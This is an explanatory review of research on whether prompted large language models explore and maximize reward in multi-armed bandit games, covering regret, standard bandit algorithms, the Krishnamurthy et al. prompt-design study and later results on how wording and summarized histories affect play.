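# Exploration and reward maximization by prompted language models

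## What is tested when a language model plays a bandit through its prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers use these models to make decisions by describing a task in words, asking for an action, adding the result to the text and asking again. The simplest task they use is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose average payouts differ and are unknown to the player. A good player tries several arms to find out which pays best, then mostly sticks with that one. The model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the game, so any improvement in its choices has to come from the text in the prompt. Researchers want to know how much the choices improve, how much the improvement depends on wording, and whether that improvement counts as pursuing a goal.

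### The models

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these give the probability of a whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous body of text. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities. A model playing a bandit at temperature 1 will therefore sometimes try a different arm by chance.

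A model with only this training is called a pretrained model or base model. It can only continue text. After "What is the capital of France?", it may write "Paris", or "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

Developers usually train the model further. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides this later training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the form of an answer from examples; preference tuning, which scores answers with a learned model of preferences; and reinforcement learning, which scores them with a program such as a unit test. A chat model has been trained on instructions, and usually on human preferences, and answers as an assistant. A reasoning model has been trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

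Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole training process for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then made two main models from it: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes its reasoning first. Researchers can give every model in such a family the same task and attribute any difference to the later training. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) proposes this comparison, with the base model as the cleanest view of what raw prediction does. It also warns that a base model may not follow the answer format. In a bandit, a base model can therefore do badly simply by writing something other than the name of an arm.

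These kinds of model overlap more than their labels suggest. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the later part of base training, so their "pretrained" model had already been trained on plenty of assistant-style text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a cue of a few tokens can get a base model to reason, and that reinforcement learning makes those cues more probable. So at least part of what looks like a new ability in a reasoning model was available earlier but rarely appeared.

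The term "completion model" also causes confusion. It refers to any model that takes text and returns a continuation, however the model was trained. Some completion models have had instruction training, so their results don't necessarily apply to models trained only to predict text.

All these models show in-context learning: information in the prompt changes their outputs while their weights stay the same. For example, given a few pairs of numbers and the first number of a new pair, a model will often supply a sensible second number. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), the first large bandit study of such models, points out that most research on in-context learning concerns this kind of prediction. In the harder variant, in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt contains the model's past actions and their rewards, and the model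 has to decide what to try next.

### The loop

Most work that combines language models with bandits has a different purpose. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, review over a hundred papers in which bandit algorithms tune parts of a language-model system, or language models supply parts of a bandit algorithm. In the experiments that matter here the model plays on its own. One round of the basic version by Krishnamurthy and colleagues goes like this:

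1. The researchers' code writes a prompt. It describes a room with five buttons (blue, green, red, yellow and purple), each paying 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability, and gives the number of rounds. It adds the instruction "Your goal is to maximize the total reward". Then comes the history so far, for example that blue paid 1 and green paid 0.
2. The model returns a short text with the name of one colour in an agreed format.
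3. The code reads the colour, looks up that button's hidden probability and draws a 1 or a 0. It draws nothing for the other four buttons, so nobody learns what they would have paid.
4. The code adds the choice and the reward to the history and sends the whole prompt again.

The model's only memory between calls is the history in the prompt, where rewards appear as digits in the text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward changes the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely, whether or not the agent is trying to get reward. Here, a reward of 1 affects later choices only through how the model processes the prompt.

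The prompt also includes the goal, so a model that plays well is following an instruction to collect reward, which is different from having its own interest in reward.

Researchers can vary nearly every part of the prompt. They can list the history round by round, or summarize it as the number of presses and the average reward for each button. They can hint that exploring is worthwhile, present the buttons as advertisements, or ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined five such yes-or-no choices into 32 prompt designs. Testing each design takes many model calls, because the result of a single game is mostly luck and the game has to be repeated. Twenty games of 100 rounds take 2,000 calls.

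### The bandit and its regret

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". In the standard story, a gambler faces a row of identical-looking machines. According to Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the original application was medical trials. A doctor with two treatments wants to give the next patient the better one, but must try both to learn which that is.

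A bandit has $K$ arms and is played for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the player picks an arm $a_t$ and sees a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The mean reward of arm $a$ is $\mu(a)$, and the best mean is $\mu^*$. In this literature the reward is usually 0 or 1, so $\mu(a)$ is the probability of a 1. Choosing an arm to learn about it is exploration, and choosing the arm that looks best so far is exploitation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the bandit as the simplest possible setting for the conflict between the two, since it has no further structure to use.

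Researchers score a player by its regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$R(T)=\mu^*T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

The formula uses the arms' true means, not the rewards drawn, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret. If the arms pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, every pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. How regret grows matters most. A player who keeps pulling a worse arm at a steady rate has regret proportional to $T$, while the regret of good algorithms grows only with the logarithm of $T$. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) cites a result by Lai and Robbins that regret cannot grow more slowly than that.

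### Four rules for choosing an arm

The greedy algorithm tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far, $\bar\mu_t(a)$. It can settle permanently on a worse arm after only two pulls.

When the two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first pull of the good arm gives 0 and the first pull of the bad arm gives 1 with probability (1 − 0.6) × 0.4 = 0.16. The good arm then has an average of 0, and the bad arm's one success keeps its average above 0 whatever its later pulls give. So greedy never returns to the good arm. In a game of 100 rounds, it pulls the bad arm 99 times and has a regret of 99 × 0.2 = 19.8, close to the maximum of 20.

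The true failure rate is higher than 16%, because greedy can also settle on the bad arm after a tie. The first pulls of both arms give 0 with probability 0.24, and greedy then keeps choosing whichever arm first gives a reward. If it breaks ties at random, that is the bad arm in 40% of cases, which adds almost another 10 percentage points.

*A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives this same mechanism as the reason greedy's regret generally grows in proportion to $T$. Starting with more pulls of each arm lowers the chance of such a failure only slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a proof that with $n$ initial pulls per arm, this chance shrinks no faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

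The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy, which picks an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what greedy does. This ensures that no arm is permanently abandoned, but the random pulls never stop. With two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a player who has already identified the better arm still pulls the worse one in 5% of rounds. Auer and colleagues show that logarithmic regret is possible if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In their simulations, a well-tuned version of this rule nearly always did best, but performance fell quickly when the tuning was poor.

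UCB, short for upper confidence bound, decides where to explore by looking at how little it has seen of each arm. It adds a bonus to each average and picks the arm with the highest total:

$$\text{UCB}_t(a)=\bar\mu_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

Here $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled arm $a$. The bonus is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as the player pulls it more. Slivkins explains that an arm can have a high total because it gives high rewards or because the player knows little about it, and that either is a good reason to choose it.

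Suppose that at round 24 arm A has 20 pulls and an average of 0.6, while arm B has 4 pulls and an average of 0.5. The bonus for A is $\sqrt{2\ln 24/20}\approx 0.56$, for a total of about 1.16. The bonus for B is $\sqrt{2\ln 24/4}\approx 1.26$, for a total of about 1.76. UCB therefore picks B, while greedy picks A. If B's average stayed at 0.5, UCB would pull B eleven times in a row before A moved ahead. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a smaller bonus, $\sqrt{1/n_t(a)}$, which explores less and tends to do well in practice. It also picks B, but switches to A after six pulls.

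Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by drawing lots. For each arm the player holds a belief about the unknown mean, in the form of a probability distribution. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, then after $s$ successes and $f$ failures the belief is a beta distribution:

$$\mu(a)\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$$

Each round, the rule draws one plausible mean per arm from these distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. The probability of choosing an arm therefore equals the probability that it is the best, given the evidence. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. Two of them have 1,000 pulls each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has 5 pulls with 2 successes. Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively. It almost never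 picks the arm with 400 successes but still explores the third, whose mean is much less certain. Epsilon-greedy would pick both equally often in its random pulls.

For the history at round 24 (12 successes in 20 pulls of A, 2 in 4 of B), the four rules compare as follows.

| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Averages of 0.60 and 0.50 | Always A |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | The same averages, with a 10% chance of a random arm | A in 95% of cases, B in 5% |
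| UCB | Totals of 1.16 and 1.76 | Always B |
| Thompson sampling | One random draw per arm from the beliefs | A in about 65% of cases, B in about 35% |

UCB's exploration is directed, because its bonus steers it toward the arm with the least data. Epsilon-greedy explores randomly, through noise in its choices. Thompson sampling does some of both, since its noise is larger for arms with less data. A language model at temperature 1 explores somewhat randomly because its outputs are sampled, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also test at temperature 0, where sampling noise cannot cause a switch to another arm.

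None of the four rules depends on the order of past rounds. Counts and averages are enough, so a summarized history contains everything an ideal player could use.

UCB's mathematical guarantee is of little use in experiments this short. For two arms with a gap of 0.2, the regret bound that Auer and colleagues prove is about 185 after 100 rounds, but even a player who always chose the worse arm would have a regret of only 20. The bound doesn't fall below that player's regret until nearly 1,500 rounds. Researchers therefore run UCB and Thompson sampling on the same bandits as the language model and compare the results.

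### What good play would be evidence of

Bandit experiments bear on whether prompting alone can make a text predictor behave as if it had a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual test, comparing a system's actions with those of an ideal player who has the goal. Bandits suit this test well because a strong player can be written in a few lines of code. The paper also points out that a system can fail the test because it lacks the skill, whatever its goals. For example, a model that miscounts a list of 80 rewards will play badly even if all its actions are aimed at reward.

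Success is ambiguous too. Suppose the history shows eight presses of blue with six rewards and two presses of green with none, and the model names blue. It may have chosen blue because blue is likely to give a reward. Or it may be imitating people. The web is full of bandit tutorials, game logs and stories about gamblers, and most of their writers prefer the option that has been giving rewards, so "blue" is the likely next word. The model could also have ignored the rewards and repeated "blue" because it makes up eight of the ten choices, since repeating the most common word is a decent guess in a lot of text.

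This last problem gets worse when the model plays well, because once it has found the best arm, it fills the record with that arm's name. Researchers can get around this by giving the model an artificial history in which the most frequent arm gives low rewards. It is much harder to tell whether a model is pursuing reward or imitating people who do, because a good enough imitator makes the same choices as those people as long as the situation resembles something they wrote about. Exploration can be imitated too, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite proofs that a model trained on suitable records can reproduce UCB or Thompson sampling.

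*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that there is an objective fact to find. On its view, a measurement of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right, but there are narrower claims that an experiment can settle, and they get stronger as they go:

1. The model reads the reward. If a researcher changes the rewards in the history and nothing else, the model's choices change.
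2. Its choices improve. Later rounds bring in more reward than earlier ones, averaged over many games.
3. It gives up reward now in order to learn. It picks an arm with a lower average because it has seen little of that arm, and does this less as the evidence comes in.
4. It pursues reward across different prompts and tasks. The behaviour survives new wording, a new story around the arms, another format for the history, and problems that are not bandits at all.

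Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. Greedy uses the rewards it observes, and its choices improve on average, but it never sacrifices expected reward for information. A rising reward curve therefore cannot show that a model explores. UCB explores very well, but it is a formula for bandits and does not apply to other tasks. For a language model, the claim about different prompts and tasks needs separate evidence, however well the model does with five buttons.

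## Do chat models explore a simple bandit without special help?

Chat models mostly don't explore a simple bandit without special help. In 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues had three chat models play bandits under dozens of prompt designs, and only one combination of model and prompt explored reliably. Smaller tests had given more promising results, largely because their games were too short or too easy for exploration to matter.

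### The first small tests

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on the horizon task, a bandit that psychologists use on people. The player first sees four results from two slot machines, without choosing which machine produces them, and then makes either one or six choices. Exploring the machine with fewer results can help when six choices remain, but it is pointless when only one does, because the player can't use what it learns. People choose that machine more often in the six-choice version, and this difference is the sign of directed exploration.

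GPT-3's choices showed no such difference. Its average regret was still lower than people's (2.72 against 3.24), so it did well at the task without exploring in this sense. It also tended to pick the machine that appeared more often in the record, even when it had no reason to. Binz and Schulz suspect this comes partly from training on prediction, where repetition is often a good guess.

*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-002, a completion model with instruction training. The model played in five "casinos" in a row, each with two new slot machines and ten rounds, and its prompt kept the record of earlier casinos. It did worse than greedy in the first casino, but after four it matched greedy and was slightly behind UCB. It generally avoided the machine it had less information about, the reverse of what UCB does, and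 it became greedier from casino to casino. Ten rounds are too few to separate greedy from UCB, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out, so we can learn little from the model matching greedy here.

*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of six games for language models, reported the best early scores. Its bandit has two machines and 50 rounds, and each model played it 20 times. The score is how often the model picked the better machine, divided by a human player's result. GPT-4 scored 1.00, the older text-davinci-003 scored 1.04, and the version of Anthropic's Claude available at the time scored 0.72.

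But the two machines' chances of paying differed by 0.6, so a model can match people on this bandit with hardly any exploration. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, the first two pulls trap the greedy strategy on the bad machine in only 4% of games, compared with 16% if the chances are 0.6 and 0.4.

### A harder game and 32 prompts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built a game in which a player who doesn't explore will often fail. The hard version has five buttons. The best one gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The easy version has four buttons. The best one gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other three with probability 0.25, a gap of 0.5.

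They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, both in versions from June 2023, and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The GPT-4 version is one of the two that had matched people in SmartPlay. Each prompt combined five choices:

| Part of the prompt | Basic version | Alternative | Why the alternative might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Buttons in a room | Advertisements on a website | Recommendation systems often use bandit algorithms, so the story may invoke what the model knows about them |
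| Framing | Neutral | A hint to explore | It may invoke the same knowledge |
| History | A list of every round | Presses and average reward per button | The model may count or average wrongly |
| Answer | One button | A probability for each button | The model may find a good mixture but be unable to draw from it |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Step-by-step reasoning first | This helps on many other tasks |

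The hint is short. In the advertising story, it says that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation. In the buttons story, the printed example opens with "You are a bandit algorithm".

The researchers ran the prompts that ask for a single button at temperatures 0 and 1. When the model returned probabilities instead, they kept the temperature at 0 and had their code draw a button from those probabilities, so that randomness came from only one source. This gives 48 settings per model, plus 24 more for GPT-4, which they also tested with a stronger request for reasoning.

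A standard game lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 games in every setting, about 200,000 calls in all. GPT-4 cost ten times as much, so it played only 10 games in each of ten settings of the hard buttons game, and 3 games per setting in the easy game and the advertising story. Llama 2 played 10 games in each of 32 settings, on the hard version only. As a check, GPT-4 also played longer games of 200 and 500 rounds in a few settings. UCB, Thompson sampling and greedy each played 1,000 games for comparison.

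### Why the researchers did not rely on reward

Ten games are too few to compare players by total reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale reward so that 0 is the expected total for a player who never presses the best button and 1 is the expected total for a player who always presses it. In the hard game, these totals are 40 and 60 rewards in 100 rounds. UCB's median is 0.55 and greedy's is 0.40, a difference of only 3 rewards.

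Random draws alone change the total for a single game by about 5 rewards. Totals for the greedy algorithm vary by about 10, because it settles on the best button in some games and a worse one in others. An average over ten such games will typically be off by about 3 rewards (own estimate), which is as large as the difference being measured.

The researchers therefore counted two kinds of behaviour that should hurt a player in the long run. A suffix failure is a game in which the player never chooses the best arm again after some round. For $N$ games of $T$ rounds, its frequency from round $t$ on is

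$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\text{in game } R\text{, no choice of the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\}$$

The main results use $t=T/2$, so they count games in which the player never chooses the best arm in the second half. More rounds are unlikely to help in such a game, because a player who doesn't try the best arm can't find out that it is the best.

Pressing buttons at random avoids suffix failures completely, so a second statistic has to catch players who never settle. Let $f_a(t,R)$ be the fraction of the first $t$ rounds of game $R$ in which the player chose arm $a$. Then

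$$\text{MinFrac}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{R=1}^{N}\min_a f_a(t,R)$$

is the average share of the least-used arm. Multiplied by the number of arms $K$, it runs from 0, when the player leaves at least one arm untouched in every game, to 1, when it uses all arms equally. A uniform-like failure is a run in which this number stays well above the values for UCB and Thompson sampling and doesn't fall as the game goes on. There is no fixed cut-off, which matters later.

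### What GPT-4 did

These are the results for GPT-4 in the hard buttons game after 100 rounds. Temperature is 0 unless the row says otherwise.

| Player | Suffix failures | $K\cdot$MinFrac | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
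| Basic + reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Basic + probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Hint + summary + reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| The same, temperature 1 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| The same, with probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Hint + summary + reinforced reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of five out of ten games, about as often as the greedy algorithm. Its $K\cdot$MinFrac of 0.03 means it pressed its least-used button 0.6 times per game on average, so in several games it left at least one button unpressed.

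Yet its median reward is higher than UCB's. In some games the model found the best button early and kept pressing it, while in others it hardly ever pressed it. The lucky games beat UCB, which keeps trying the other buttons, and over 100 rounds they can raise the median. The problem was clearer in 20 longer games of 500 rounds, where more than 60% had suffix failures and the average reward was well below UCB's.

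Random sampling at temperature 1 barely helped, as the model still had suffix failures in four games out of ten. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) likewise reports that a higher temperature mainly changes how the behaviour looks. Reasoning, a summary or a hint didn't help either when the researchers added only one of them to the basic prompt. The results of 50%, 60% and 70% differ by only one or two games, which is too little to rank these changes.

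When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 no longer had suffix failures, but it spread its presses too evenly. In two such settings, extended to 200 rounds and 20 games, $K\cdot$MinFrac did not fall over time and the reward stayed clearly below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

This depends on the story. With advertisements in place of buttons, the same request led the model to leave at least one option untried in every game and produced suffix failures in two out of three games. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. In the advertising story, all eight of its probability prompts gave the same statistics: 70% suffix failures, a MinFrac of zero, and "greedy" choices in every round. A player who always named the same advertisement would produce these statistics too, and its choices would count as greedy because the only option it had tried would also be the best it had tried. A high share of greedy choices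 therefore doesn't show that a model is using the rewards.

In the easy buttons game, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in any of the nine settings, though each setting was tested with only three games. In most of these settings, GPT-4 made the greedy choice in over 90% of rounds. The greedy algorithm does well in this game, with a median reward of 0.92 against 0.88 for UCB. This fits the good result in SmartPlay.

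The other two models were worse. GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of games when its prompt combined the hint, the summary and reasoning. In the hard buttons game, it had no suffix failures in two settings at temperature 1, but the $K\cdot$MinFrac values of 0.41 and 0.66 show that it spread its presses too evenly. Llama 2's suffix failure rate in the buttons game ranged from 50% to 100% across settings. In many of these settings it almost never pressed the least-used button, whereas the greedy rule tries every button at least once.

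Newer models can fail in the same way. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) used the same suffix statistic on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model failed in 90% of 20 games of 500 rounds at temperature 0, compared with 1% for UCB and 47% for greedy. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models repeatedly choose which of two other agents gets a task. They commit to one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one.

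### The one setting that worked

GPT-4 passed both tests with the hint, the summarized history and "reinforced" reasoning, meaning that the prompt asked for reasoning twice. GPT-4 did not reliably write out any reasoning when asked only in the opening instructions, so the researchers repeated the request at the end of the message containing the history. With the repeated request, suffix failures fell from three games in ten to none, and the share of greedy choices fell from 93% to 69%. The drop in failures could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.2, own calculation).

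A setting that comes out best among several, on ten games each, may simply have been lucky. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran it again for 40 games of 200 rounds, beside a version that differed only in listing every round instead of summarizing:

| Player, 200 rounds | Suffix failures | $K\cdot$MinFrac | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
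| Greedy | 47% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, summarized history | 3% | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, full list of rounds | 12% | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The success held up, and plots of single games show the model often switching buttons and slowly converging on the best one, much as Thompson sampling does. The researchers conclude that the summary matters, which worries them because it is often unclear how to summarize the past in more complicated tasks.

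The evidence for the summary is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The two failure rates correspond to about five failures and one failure in 40 games each. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.2 for that difference (own calculation), so it could well be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing rates of 12% and 3% would take more than a hundred games, or over 20,000 calls, with each prompt. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), which adopts both failure statistics, also warns against sweeping claims from 20 games.

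GPT-4 with the full list does seem to do worse than UCB. A player with UCB's 2% failure rate would have only about a one in a thousand chance of failing five or more of 40 games (also own calculation). This weakness is probably real, but the experiment doesn't establish that summarizing fixes it.

The summary, however, earned a lower median reward (0.54) than the full list (0.65) and even greedy (0.60). Exploration lowers reward early on, and the argument for the summary is that it would overtake the others in longer games. That is plausible because few of its games got stuck, but the researchers did not run it beyond 200 rounds.

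Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result by processing the history differently. Their paper, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, mostly studies games in which the player learns after each round the reward every option would have given. GPT-4 often achieves low regret in these games, but they don't require exploration. A later version of the paper added the hard five-button game. The prompt asks for reasoning and probabilities, and the code re-weights each observed result to correct for how rarely the model chose that button.

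With this correction, GPT-4 had no suffix failures and a $K\cdot$MinFrac of 0.27. Without it, $K\cdot$MinFrac was 0.38, which Park and colleagues count as a uniform-like failure. The median reward was 0.46 either way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had called their own setting a success at 0.33. Over 100 rounds, 0.33 and 0.38 differ by one press of the least-used button, so the line between success and failure is partly a matter of judgement. The newer GPT-4o failed in a different way without the correction, with suffix failures in 20% of games. It had none with the correction.

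### Looking for the cause in single rounds

A model could fail because it is too greedy or because it spreads its choices too evenly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to find out which by examining single decisions. They used a random player, UCB and Thompson sampling to generate 50 histories each, with 30 rounds per history. They then showed these histories to GPT-3.5 under four prompts and recorded how often it picked the button with the best average reward and how often it picked the least-used one.

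The results depended heavily on which player had produced the history. Even UCB picked the least-used button in 46% of the random player's histories but in only 9% of its own. With two of the prompts, GPT-3.5's choices looked clearly unlike those of the good algorithms. It made the greedy choice in 82% to 94% of cases with a summary alone, and in about 20% with a hint alone, no more than by guessing randomly among five buttons. With the basic prompt, with or without added reasoning, its decisions fell within the range of the good algorithms, although both prompts fail in full games.

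One reason may be that small differences per round add up. A player with a 5% chance per round of returning to a neglected button will go 50 rounds without pressing it in about 8% of games. With a 1% chance, this happens in 61% of games. Fifty histories are too few to reliably distinguish 5% from 1%. The test also used only GPT-3.5, so it is only weak evidence about why GPT-4 got stuck.

A model can also fail because it misreads its record, regardless of how much it tends to explore. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) asks models to name the best arm given a finished history. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to get worse at this as the history grows and as the difference between the arms shrinks. This weakness explains part of their trouble with bandits when the history isn't summarized.

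### Only chat models

All three models in the 2024 study had been through chat training, so we can't tell from its results whether that training made them explore less, or whether a model trained only on prediction would do better. Wu and colleagues tested both a pretrained model and a chat model made from it on their easy bandit. The pretrained model, LLaMA-13B, scored 0.68 of the human result, and the chat model, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.64. That difference is too small to show which model is better on 20 games.

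## How much do wording and summarized history change the result?

Changing the prompt can move a model's play on the same bandit from nearly as good as UCB's to nearly the worst possible. This makes results hard to interpret, because a prompt can include information or advice that the model would otherwise have to work out itself. The only prompt that succeeded with GPT-4 in the 2024 study included both a summary of past play and a hint about strategy.

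When the prompt summarizes the history, the researchers' code counts the presses and computes the averages. The model still has to weigh the averages against the counts, as UCB does with its bonus.

A hint names the strategy but contains no numbers, so the model has to carry the strategy out, and it can fail even when it knows how. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) prints an answer from Google's Gemma 2 27B, which the researchers had told to follow UCB, write down the formula and compute a value for every button. The model got the values roughly right and noted that untried buttons have an infinite value, but then chose the button with the best average. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), a milder hint encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" also did not improve play in bandits with three and five arms.

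*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* puts even more of the algorithm into the prompts. It splits Thompson sampling into separate requests, one for making the random draws and one for picking the highest draw. The model had little difficulty with the second step, but in many games the draws favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and play stayed close to greedy.

Meaningful names suggest which option is best before the model receives any reward. If fields are called "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", the model has to choose how much to rely on the names and when to test them.

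### Early results from the horizon task

In *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023) tested three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, on the horizon task, in which GPT-3 had earlier shown no directed exploration. They varied the prompt and the temperature, and the prompt mattered more. Step-by-step reasoning lowered regret, but a prompt that mentioned step-by-step thinking and then required an immediate answer raised it.

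gpt-3.5-turbo also received two kinds of hint. When given each machine's average reward and told to base its choice on those averages, the model had lower regret than people. When told to pick the machine it had seen less often, it did worse than random choice. That second instruction is only half of UCB, because it ignores the average rewards.

Loya and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the prompt produce a human-like balance of exploration and exploitation, because regret falls over the six choices. But a greedy player's regret can fall too. They also compared prompts at the temperature where each model's regret fell most steeply. Their results show that wording has a large effect on regret, but not that the models explored, and the best prompt told the model to exploit.

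### Raw lists, summaries and UCB's own numbers

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *EVOLVE*. They built 16 bandits by combining four choices: 5 or 20 arms, yes-or-no or continuous rewards, an easy or a hard version, and arms presented as videos with meaningless names or as clothes with names like "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". They tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and 9B, and two larger ones, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, with 30 games per setting.

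The model received the history as a raw list, as a summary, or with "algorithm-guided support", which includes UCB's two quantities for each arm, the average and the bonus. With that support, the model only has to add two numbers per arm and pick the highest total. All the published prompts also advise balancing exploration and exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of naming the strategy.

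Two other tasks are contextual bandits, in which the best choice depends on information that changes every round. In each of 200 rounds, the model recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a new user. The prompt gives the user's age, occupation and location, along with five numbers that describe their taste. The researchers derived these numbers and the rewards from real film ratings.

The score is a player's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other players that it wins. Each comparison covers one task, and a player wins if its total reward is higher by a statistically significant margin.

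| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Flash | Pro | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw list | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| UCB's quantities | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |

UCB itself won 90.6% of its comparisons in the ordinary bandits, and its contextual version, LinUCB, won 96.4% in the film task. These rates depend on the opponents. Of the 32 language-model players in the ordinary bandits, 14 are versions of the weak Gemma models, so a player that beat only those would win about 44% of its comparisons (own calculation). Each player's film result is based on only 28 comparisons.

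The summary helped the larger models but not Gemma 9B. Adding UCB's quantities to the summary did not help any of the four models overall in the ordinary bandits. The effect varied with the number of arms. Compared with the raw list, the summary with UCB's quantities lowered Flash's win rate from 33.6% to 26.6% with 5 arms but raised it from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20.

Nie and colleagues also report how often each player chose the best arm in the bandits with yes-or-no rewards. Over 1,000 rounds, UCB chose it 65.0% of the time, Pro 23.5% with the summary and 23.9% with UCB's quantities, and Flash 10.7% with the summary. Random choice would average 12.5% across these tasks (own calculation), so Flash was no better than chance. Pro clearly did not add the two numbers and pick the arm with the highest total, which would have matched UCB.

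Pro sampled widely at first and then often settled on the wrong arm, so too little early exploration doesn't explain its result. In the first 100 rounds, it pulled its least-used arm almost as often as UCB did. After about round 250, it rarely pulled that arm, but it chose an arm other than the best one in roughly three quarters of the last 250 rounds (own calculation from the reported shares).

The researchers also fitted each player's regret with a curve:

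$$f(T)=\frac{\lambda_1(\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}}+\beta T+\lambda_2$$

Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the two best arms and $\beta$ is a steady loss per round, which should be zero for a good player. They report that Pro gets $\beta$ close to zero when given a summary or UCB's quantities, while the Gemma models mostly do not. Pro missed the best arm so often in late rounds that its regret can have flattened in only a minority of the tasks with yes-or-no rewards.

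### Why averages stop helping

A summary of averages is much shorter than the full history only if the player has chosen each arm many times. With 50 arms and 100 rounds, the player pulls each arm about twice, so the summary is still half as long as the full list. Each average can also only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that contextual bandits have the same problem, because the player needs a separate average for every combination of context and arm.

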